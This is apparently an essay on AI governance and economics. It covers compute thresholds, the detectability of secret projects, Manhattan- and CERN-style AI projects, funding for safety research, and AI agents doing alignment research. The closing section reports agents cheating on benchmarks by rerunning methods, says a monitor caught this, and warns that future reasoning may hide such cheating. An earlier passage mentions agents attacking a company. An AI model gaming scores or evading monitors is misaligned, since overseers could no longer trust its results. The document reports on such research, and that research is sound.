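Power and buildings are harder to conceal. Satellite images helped Epoch AI estimate the size of the cluster behind GPT-4.5, and governments have better satellites. Sastry and colleagues caution that most large data centres don't contain AI supercomputers, and that an image of the roof may not show which ones do. They add that a determined government could build underground, though at a much higher cost.

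A secret project can be exposed when its staff drop out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb. Secret AI projects would be hard to hide for the same reason, since the people they need are few and well known. Any employee may also blow the whistle, and California and Illinois both protect those who do. Replacing engineers with AI agents weakens this check because it leaves fewer people who could report on the project.

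Governments would rely on all three signs to verify an international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do it. Three use hardware, such as security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through methods such as interviews by inspectors and whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually check compliance for projects with thousands of chips, but that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested.

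Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a much stricter agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Scher wants the limits this low because he estimates that catch-up is fast. But 16 H100s cost about half a million dollars and draw about 25 kilowatts, so inspectors could no longer rely on satellites or the grid to find clusters. They would have to trace the chips, including those smugglers have already sold.

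### How long a threshold works

Falling costs undermine every one of these methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the process with a simple model. A developer that invests *i* dollars gets a model with performance *p*:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. As both improve over time, more people can afford a given level of performance, and each developer gets more performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

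For a legal threshold, what matters is how soon the access effect brings a dangerous capability below the line. If the capability first takes *F* FLOP, the line is at *L*, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* a year, the time is:

$$t = \frac{\ln(F/L)}{\ln r}$$

Suppose the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls 3-fold each year, a developer could train an equally capable model below the American threshold in about two years, and below the European one in about four. If it falls 16-fold each year, these times shrink to 10 and 20 months.

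Chip counts and satellites become less effective at detecting projects in the same way. If the computing power needed falls 3-fold each year, a capability that once took 29,000 chips and 45 megawatts for 100 days would take about 360 chips and half a megawatt four years later. A few dozen people could probably run such a project, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

Legislators could lower the compute threshold as costs fall, but they would then have to regulate far more developers. Even if the threshold stays fixed, more models exceed it as spending grows. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that may be nowhere near the frontier, while the first dangerous capabilities come to require less compute than the threshold.

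Pilz and colleagues accept all this and still defend thresholds. Large investors gain from the same improvements as everyone else, so they normally reach a new capability first. If a law requires them to test for dangers and report the results to the government, officials learn what smaller developers will be able to do a year or more later. Software companies could use that time to fix the weaknesses a model finds, and laboratories could tighten their checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

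That seems right for cyberattacks, where a defender with a better model can look for the same weaknesses first. It is less reassuring for biology, which Pilz and colleagues think may strongly favour the attacker. The delay also ends if the leader publishes its weights or someone steals them, because others can then use the model without doing the training that the law restricts.

### Proposals for one large project

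Some people would go further and pool development in a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It wanted Congress to authorise multiyear government contracts with AI developers, cloud companies and data-centre operators. The commission did not set a budget, so Epoch AI assumed the sums in its calculation.

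No federal AGI project has followed. The closest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data so researchers can use AI on them, but it does not aim to build AGI. The four large technology companies already outspend the project Epoch AI imagined, which weakens the commission's case for public money.

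Europeans have usually taken CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a research council that would pool resources as CERN does, according to The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024). The most detailed budget is in *CERN for AI*, from the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes 30 to 35 billion euros over three years so that the institution can have competitive compute and pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI at once. The think tank's later *Building CERN for AI* proposes making the institution an EU joint undertaking, with tiered membership so that outside countries could join without access to sensitive technology. CERN employs roughly 2,700 people, about half as many as Anthropic.

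In February 2025 the European Union announced 20 billion euros for large computing centres, called "gigafactories", on what The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* calls a CERN-like model. The centres would rent capacity to companies and researchers, who would share machines but not a research programme. The call for bids opened only in July 2026. It offers 10 billion euros of public money for seven sites, and the EU hopes investors will add another 20 billion, according to WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

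The firm commitment is much smaller. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts it at about 1 billion euros and notes that the chips will still be American. The terms in ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* add up to the same amount for the first phase: the EU would contribute up to 100 million to each of four projects and 200 million to each of three larger ones. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, criticises the EU for drawing such headline sums largely from programmes it had already approved.

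Two smaller projects are closer to a shared laboratory.

| Project | Resources | Aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | Up to 2.5% of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year | An open model with over 400 billion parameters, in all 24 official EU languages | Won an EU competition in June 2026 |
| European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) | Over 1 billion euros, including 800 million from private partners over five years | New learning methods, models of the physical world and tools for science | Launched on 2 December 2026, to start work in the second quarter of 2027 |

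*EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the Italian company Domyn leads EUROPA. *Sovereign Compute* (aicentral) gives the share of supercomputing time and points out that Europe has no fallback if this one consortium fails.

Seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, founded EFAI with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* adds that the laboratory will be non-profit and that the private contribution combines money, computing time and engineering help. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the starting date. Even if all 800 million euros were cash for salaries, that would pay for only about 530 people at 300,000 euros a year each.

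The seven countries are also considering whether to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year. At two dollars an hour, that is worth about $200 million, or 4% of what OpenAI spent on development compute in 2024. On chips like the H100, those hours would allow one training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, with nothing left for experiments. EFAI could test ideas that universities can't afford to test, but it couldn't compete with the largest developers at scaling them up.

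### For and against concentration

The best argument for a single project is that it could pause without falling behind rivals. Anthropic has the money to pause but may not want to while its rivals continue. A single project would also have fewer sites to protect from theft, and inspectors would know where to look. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis took this reasoning further and proposed an international consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

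The argument works only if the project has no rivals. An American project that set out to beat China would leave at least two competitors, each with more reason for secrecy than a company has. The project would also be faster because it would pool existing American chips, which is an advantage for people who want AGI soon but dangerous if more time is needed for safety.

Concentrating development also concentrates power. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the main risks of any compute governance, since an authority that can withhold chips from reckless developers could also do so to political opponents. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using controls only where waiting for harm would be too late, reviewing the rules regularly and giving people legal safeguards against abuse. A single project would need stronger safeguards, because whoever controlled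 it would have no competitor with a similar system.

Employees and investors got Altman's dismissal from OpenAI reversed, which gives some reason to doubt that formal safeguards would be enough. A public project would have no investors, but it would depend just as much on a few hundred experts who could threaten to leave, and on a government that might want the system for its own purposes. With several developers, employees can move to a rival, customers can choose another model, and governments can compare the companies' safety claims.

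## What safety research costs and who pays for it

Safety research includes testing, which governments need in order to compare companies' safety claims, and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. A few mathematicians with laptops can do some alignment work, but some requires an unfinished frontier model, which donors and universities can study only with the developer's permission.

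### What each kind of work needs

Theoretical safety research costs little more than salaries. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the mathematics of explaining what a neural network does, had about four full-time staff in 2025, according to the post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, four people each working 2,000 hours a year would cost $1.2 million a year. Donors have begun to pay for larger projects. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports an initial $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

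Experiments on small open models are nearly as cheap. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues proposed about 1,600 ways of training models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to behave better. Each method had about half an hour on one H200, a slightly better chip than the H100. That is about 800 chip-hours, or about $2,400 if an H200 rents for $3 an hour. A new research group can therefore start on a small grant. The research group Timaeus received $143,000 in initial funding in August 2023, according to Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable grants. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation that has received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

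Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside its network, and its cost depends on the size of the model. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 small networks that pick out the concepts its Gemma 2 models represent. It reported using about 15 per cent of the compute it had needed to train the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. That is about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about $90,000 at the 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar used earlier. If the same percentage applied to GPT-4.5, which nobody has shown, the cost would be nearly $60 million. Researchers need a model's weights for this work, but they can learn a good deal from studying only part of its network.

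Testing a finished model costs much less than training one. In 2025 a team led by Princeton researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. The staff who design and interpret such tests cost more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 50 full-time technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and 31 and 19 at the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. Some evaluations need the developer's cooperation as well as money. For example, Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face, and that work would have been very hard without OpenAI's cooperation.

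The most expensive experiments change how a developer trains a frontier model and then measure the result. Chen and colleagues ran one on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which they could use because two of them worked at Anthropic. They did not publish the experiment's cost. An outside group that trained its own model for such work would soon run out of money. The $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, would pay for one training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and leave nothing for salaries.

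### How many people do it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These figures imply growth of about 26 per cent a year in technical work and 71 per cent in non-technical work. The post gives lower rates, 21 and 30 per cent, because it fits curves to data going back to 2010. It also assumes that each organisation has always been as large as it was in 2025, which overstates the field's early size and so understates its growth.

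The total for 2025 is probably too low. The post's staff figures are guesses based on each organisation's website, LinkedIn and publications, and they include only teams that worked full-time on safety. The figures are 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter put DeepMind's team at over 40. Another noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true number for 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

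Counts of developers' own safety staff vary even more. A columnist's tally in early 2026 found 373 safety staff at several developers, or 3.4 per cent of their employees, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in a few months, so most of the difference must come from what each count includes. The columnist did not define a safety role, and companies may use the term for people who moderate content or write policy.

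Many more people want to do safety research than the field employs. Training fellowships expected to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Experienced people are scarcer. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and its main limit is its own staff's time.

### Who pays from outside

The table gives each funder's spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving reported its own figures, and most of the others are estimates based on the funders' announcements. Some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

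| Funder | 2025, in millions of dollars | Expected for 2026, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | Over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | About 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | About 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 88 | About 88 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 20 to 40 |
| Smaller funders together | About 30 | About 60 |
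| Total | About 600 | About 1,900 |

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Many grants cover several years, so commitments differ from annual spending. Redwood will receive over $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Redwood had about ten staff in 2025. Even if it grew to 50, the grant would come to $700,000 per person a year, which makes sense only if much of it goes on compute and high salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both.

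In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", but gave no timetable. It planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much of that will go to AI resilience, which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. That $250 million is about 0.2 per cent of what the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth at the time of the restructuring.

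AISI is the main public funder of safety research and says its budget is £66 million a year. It also runs the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined the governments, companies and charities that fund it.

Several of these donors have invested in the companies whose products worry them. In 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round. The investors included the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures, although Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that the organisation directed over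 $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

Much more money may come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. They own about 10 per cent of the company, which investors valued at $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so the pledge is worth about $160 billion on paper. They can give it to any cause, but if even a tenth went to AI safety, it would match more than eight years of all the funding in the table at the 2026 rate. The rise in AI spending that makes donors look small has also made some of them very rich, which gives them a reason to want the companies to do well.

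### What developers spend, and OpenAI's 20 per cent

Developers disclose very little about their spending on safety. Anthropic names the responsible development of advanced AI as its public benefit purpose, but that purpose includes no budget. The company presumably counts safety research as research and development in its accounts.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over those four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.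 OpenAI then disbanded the team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If that compute was worth $6.8 billion, OpenAI's estimated compute bill for all of 2024, then a fifth of it spread over four years would be $340 million a year. That is 0.7 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for 2026, but nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

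### Safety's share of the total

Comparing safety spending with development spending requires a rough figure for development. OpenAI will spend about $37 billion on compute for development in 2026 if it divides its compute between development and customers as it did in 2024. Anthropic's figure is about $19 billion if research and internal use kept their two-thirds share from the first half of the year and the fourth quarter resembles the third. The two companies' total is about $55 billion. Adding staff costs and the spending of Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might raise it to $150 billion, though that is a guess.

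Outside funders might spend between $1 billion and $1.9 billion on safety. The lower figure assumes they spread their commitments over several years. The 373 safety staff at developers would cost about $450 million at Anthropic's average of $1.2 million per person.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funding | $1.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Developers' safety staff | $0.45 billion | $0.45 billion |
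| Development spending | $150 billion | $55 billion |
| Safety as a share of development | 1.0% | 4.3% |

The range of 1 to 4 per cent leaves out the compute that developers use for safety research, which could exceed everything in the table. If developers spent 5 per cent of their development budgets on this compute, the range would become 6 to 9 per cent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the true figure is 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

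Even a precise ratio would be hard to interpret. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell, so a developer can count it as either safety or product development. Comparing spending also understates the importance of theory, because employing a theorist costs much less than training a model in a data centre.

### What a donor can do if AI is expensive

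Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a self-improving AI. He soon came to think such a system would be dangerous unless its builders first worked out how to make it friendly to people. The institute still hoped a small team would solve that problem and then build the AI.

If a small team could develop transformative AI, a single donor could pay for the whole project and choose careful people, which would make a safe system easier to build. But thousands of other rich people could afford such a project too, and some would hire careless teams, so it would be harder to stop someone from building an unsafe system. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the institute now called MIRI as having ended its technical research in 2024. MIRI has since concentrated on policy and advocacy.

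Anthropic came much closer to carrying out the early plan. Its founders were worried about safety, and donors who shared that worry helped fund its start. But its operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were nearly 280 times the $124 million raised in that first large round. Customers, cloud companies and ordinary investors have supplied almost all the rest of its money, and the company now competes in the race its founders feared.

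Influence also cost donors less when developers were small. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 equals $30 million about every five hours.

Tomasik thought that altruists should choose whom to influence according to how AI develops. If a few developers will control the outcome, he advised influencing a core group of experts and their corporate or military leaders. If society as a whole will shape AI, governance, social dynamics and people without technical training matter more. Both conditions partly hold today, since a handful of companies build the models but depend on customers, regulators and suppliers. This is some reason to fund policy work as well as research.

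Research can have effects out of proportion to its cost, because developers can use a published method without paying for the research behind it. This works best when the method is cheap to apply. A method that added 5 per cent to OpenAI's development compute would cost the company about $1.8 billion a year, nearly as much as all the outside funders together expect to give. Donors who funded the invention of such a method couldn't also pay developers to adopt it, so they would have to persuade the companies to use it or governments to require it.

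*Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a hypothetical project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists, started a few months or years before somebody would otherwise build AGI. The post argues that the project would probably fail if it began with today's knowledge, because the scientists would not agree on what the problem was and would have no plan for solving it. According to the post, even 40 highly motivated leading scientists probably could not solve it in a few years, because conceptual work is hard to divide up.

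Physicists understood fission before the Manhattan Project began, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory. The post therefore recommends making a clearer case that AI is dangerous and narrowing the possible approaches to alignment. Outside donors can afford both, and this work could make a later, much larger project more likely to succeed.

### Has safety work kept pace?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that once AI reached human level, more researchers would join the field and progress could speed up suddenly. Tomasik replied that the number of people thinking about safety, ethics and social effects should multiply as well. Their work might then remain the same share of all AI work, though everyone would have less time.

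Counts of research papers give a partial measure of how much safety research has grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers at the conferences it covers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). *Brainrot* (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords at leading conferences and found about 600 papers in 2022 (9 per cent) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12 per cent). A keyword search probably picks up more papers that mention safety only in passing.

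| What grew | Period | Safety | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, *Whose Safety?* | 2020 to 2025 | 38-fold | About 3-fold (all accepted papers) |
| Papers, *Brainrot* | 2022 to 2025 | Over 3-fold | 10-fold (papers on generative AI) |
| Researchers | 2022 to 2025 | 2-fold | 2.2- to 2.7-fold |
| Money | 2024 to 2026 | 6-fold (Coefficient Giving) | 7-fold (OpenAI's compute) |

A commenter on the staff count thought the total number of AI researchers was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year.

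Tomasik's expectation holds up fairly well for funding and staff, where safety has lagged only a little. For papers, the result depends on the comparison. Safety's share of all AI research has grown a lot, but for every nine papers on generative AI, there were six on safety in 2022 and only about two in 2025. Frontier developers also publish much less than they learn, so paper counts may reflect research at universities more than research at the companies that build the largest models.

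He was also thinking of ethics and social effects, and research on these subjects has not all grown at the same pace. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, by 1,282 to 1,213. At the four machine-learning conferences that publish the most safety research, only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety or ethics focused on race.

Keeping the ratio constant may not be enough, because adding people can't speed up some of the work. New organisations, for instance, need time to hire and plan, which is why Coefficient Giving values money given now more than money given in two years.

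### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents could ease the staff shortage. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of Claude looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The agents worked for 800 hours and cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour, according to Jengar's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (2026).

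Chen and colleagues extended this in August 2026 to ten kinds of failure for which benchmarks already existed, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and giving in to attempts to get round a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the result, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed:

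$$\text{Gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another would score 40 per cent, and a method that closed none of the gap on even one benchmark would score zero overall. An automatic check rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

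The agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to a summary by Anthropic. For all ten failures, the leading method improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting agents from a human idea instead of letting them choose their own made no difference.

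Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents could try again about 150 times for each failure. Picking the best of many noisy results also overstates how good the best one is. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. With four human ideas, roughly the number for each failure, it would be only about 3 points too high. The participants may not have been the strongest researchers, and people at frontier developers would have had more time and resources.

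The same caution applies to Anthropic's most striking figures. It reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure is an average over the results of whole searches. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent.

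An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a person, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. These figures leave out the chips for training and testing, and the work of the people who built the benchmarks and designed the study.

### Cheaper research, or more dependence on developers?

Agents make safety research cheaper when somebody already knows how to measure the failure being studied. Anthropic has released the code, and a university could rent the same agents and a few chips. The saving shrinks as experiments get larger. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when an agent works on a task for days. If each of the 1,600 methods had needed 64 chips for a day instead of one chip for half an hour, the training would have cost about $7.4 million instead of $2,400.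 Cheap agents would then make compute a larger share of the total cost, as they seem to do in other AI research.

Safety researchers need access to models as well as money. Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one closed 65 per cent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent. The test covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the full training. But if results like this hold up, much of the most useful safety research will happen on unreleased models, and a donor with plenty of money for agents would still have to ask a developer for the weights.

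Agents also need supervision. A monitor caught them cheating in 2.4 per cent of cases, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which still usually revealed attempts to cheat, but Anthropic warns that future models' reasoning might not. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that on problems without benchmarks, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors, the people checking an automated researcher's work could miss its mistakes. Those problems still need experienced researchers, as does turning a newly discovered failure into a benchmark that agents can work on.
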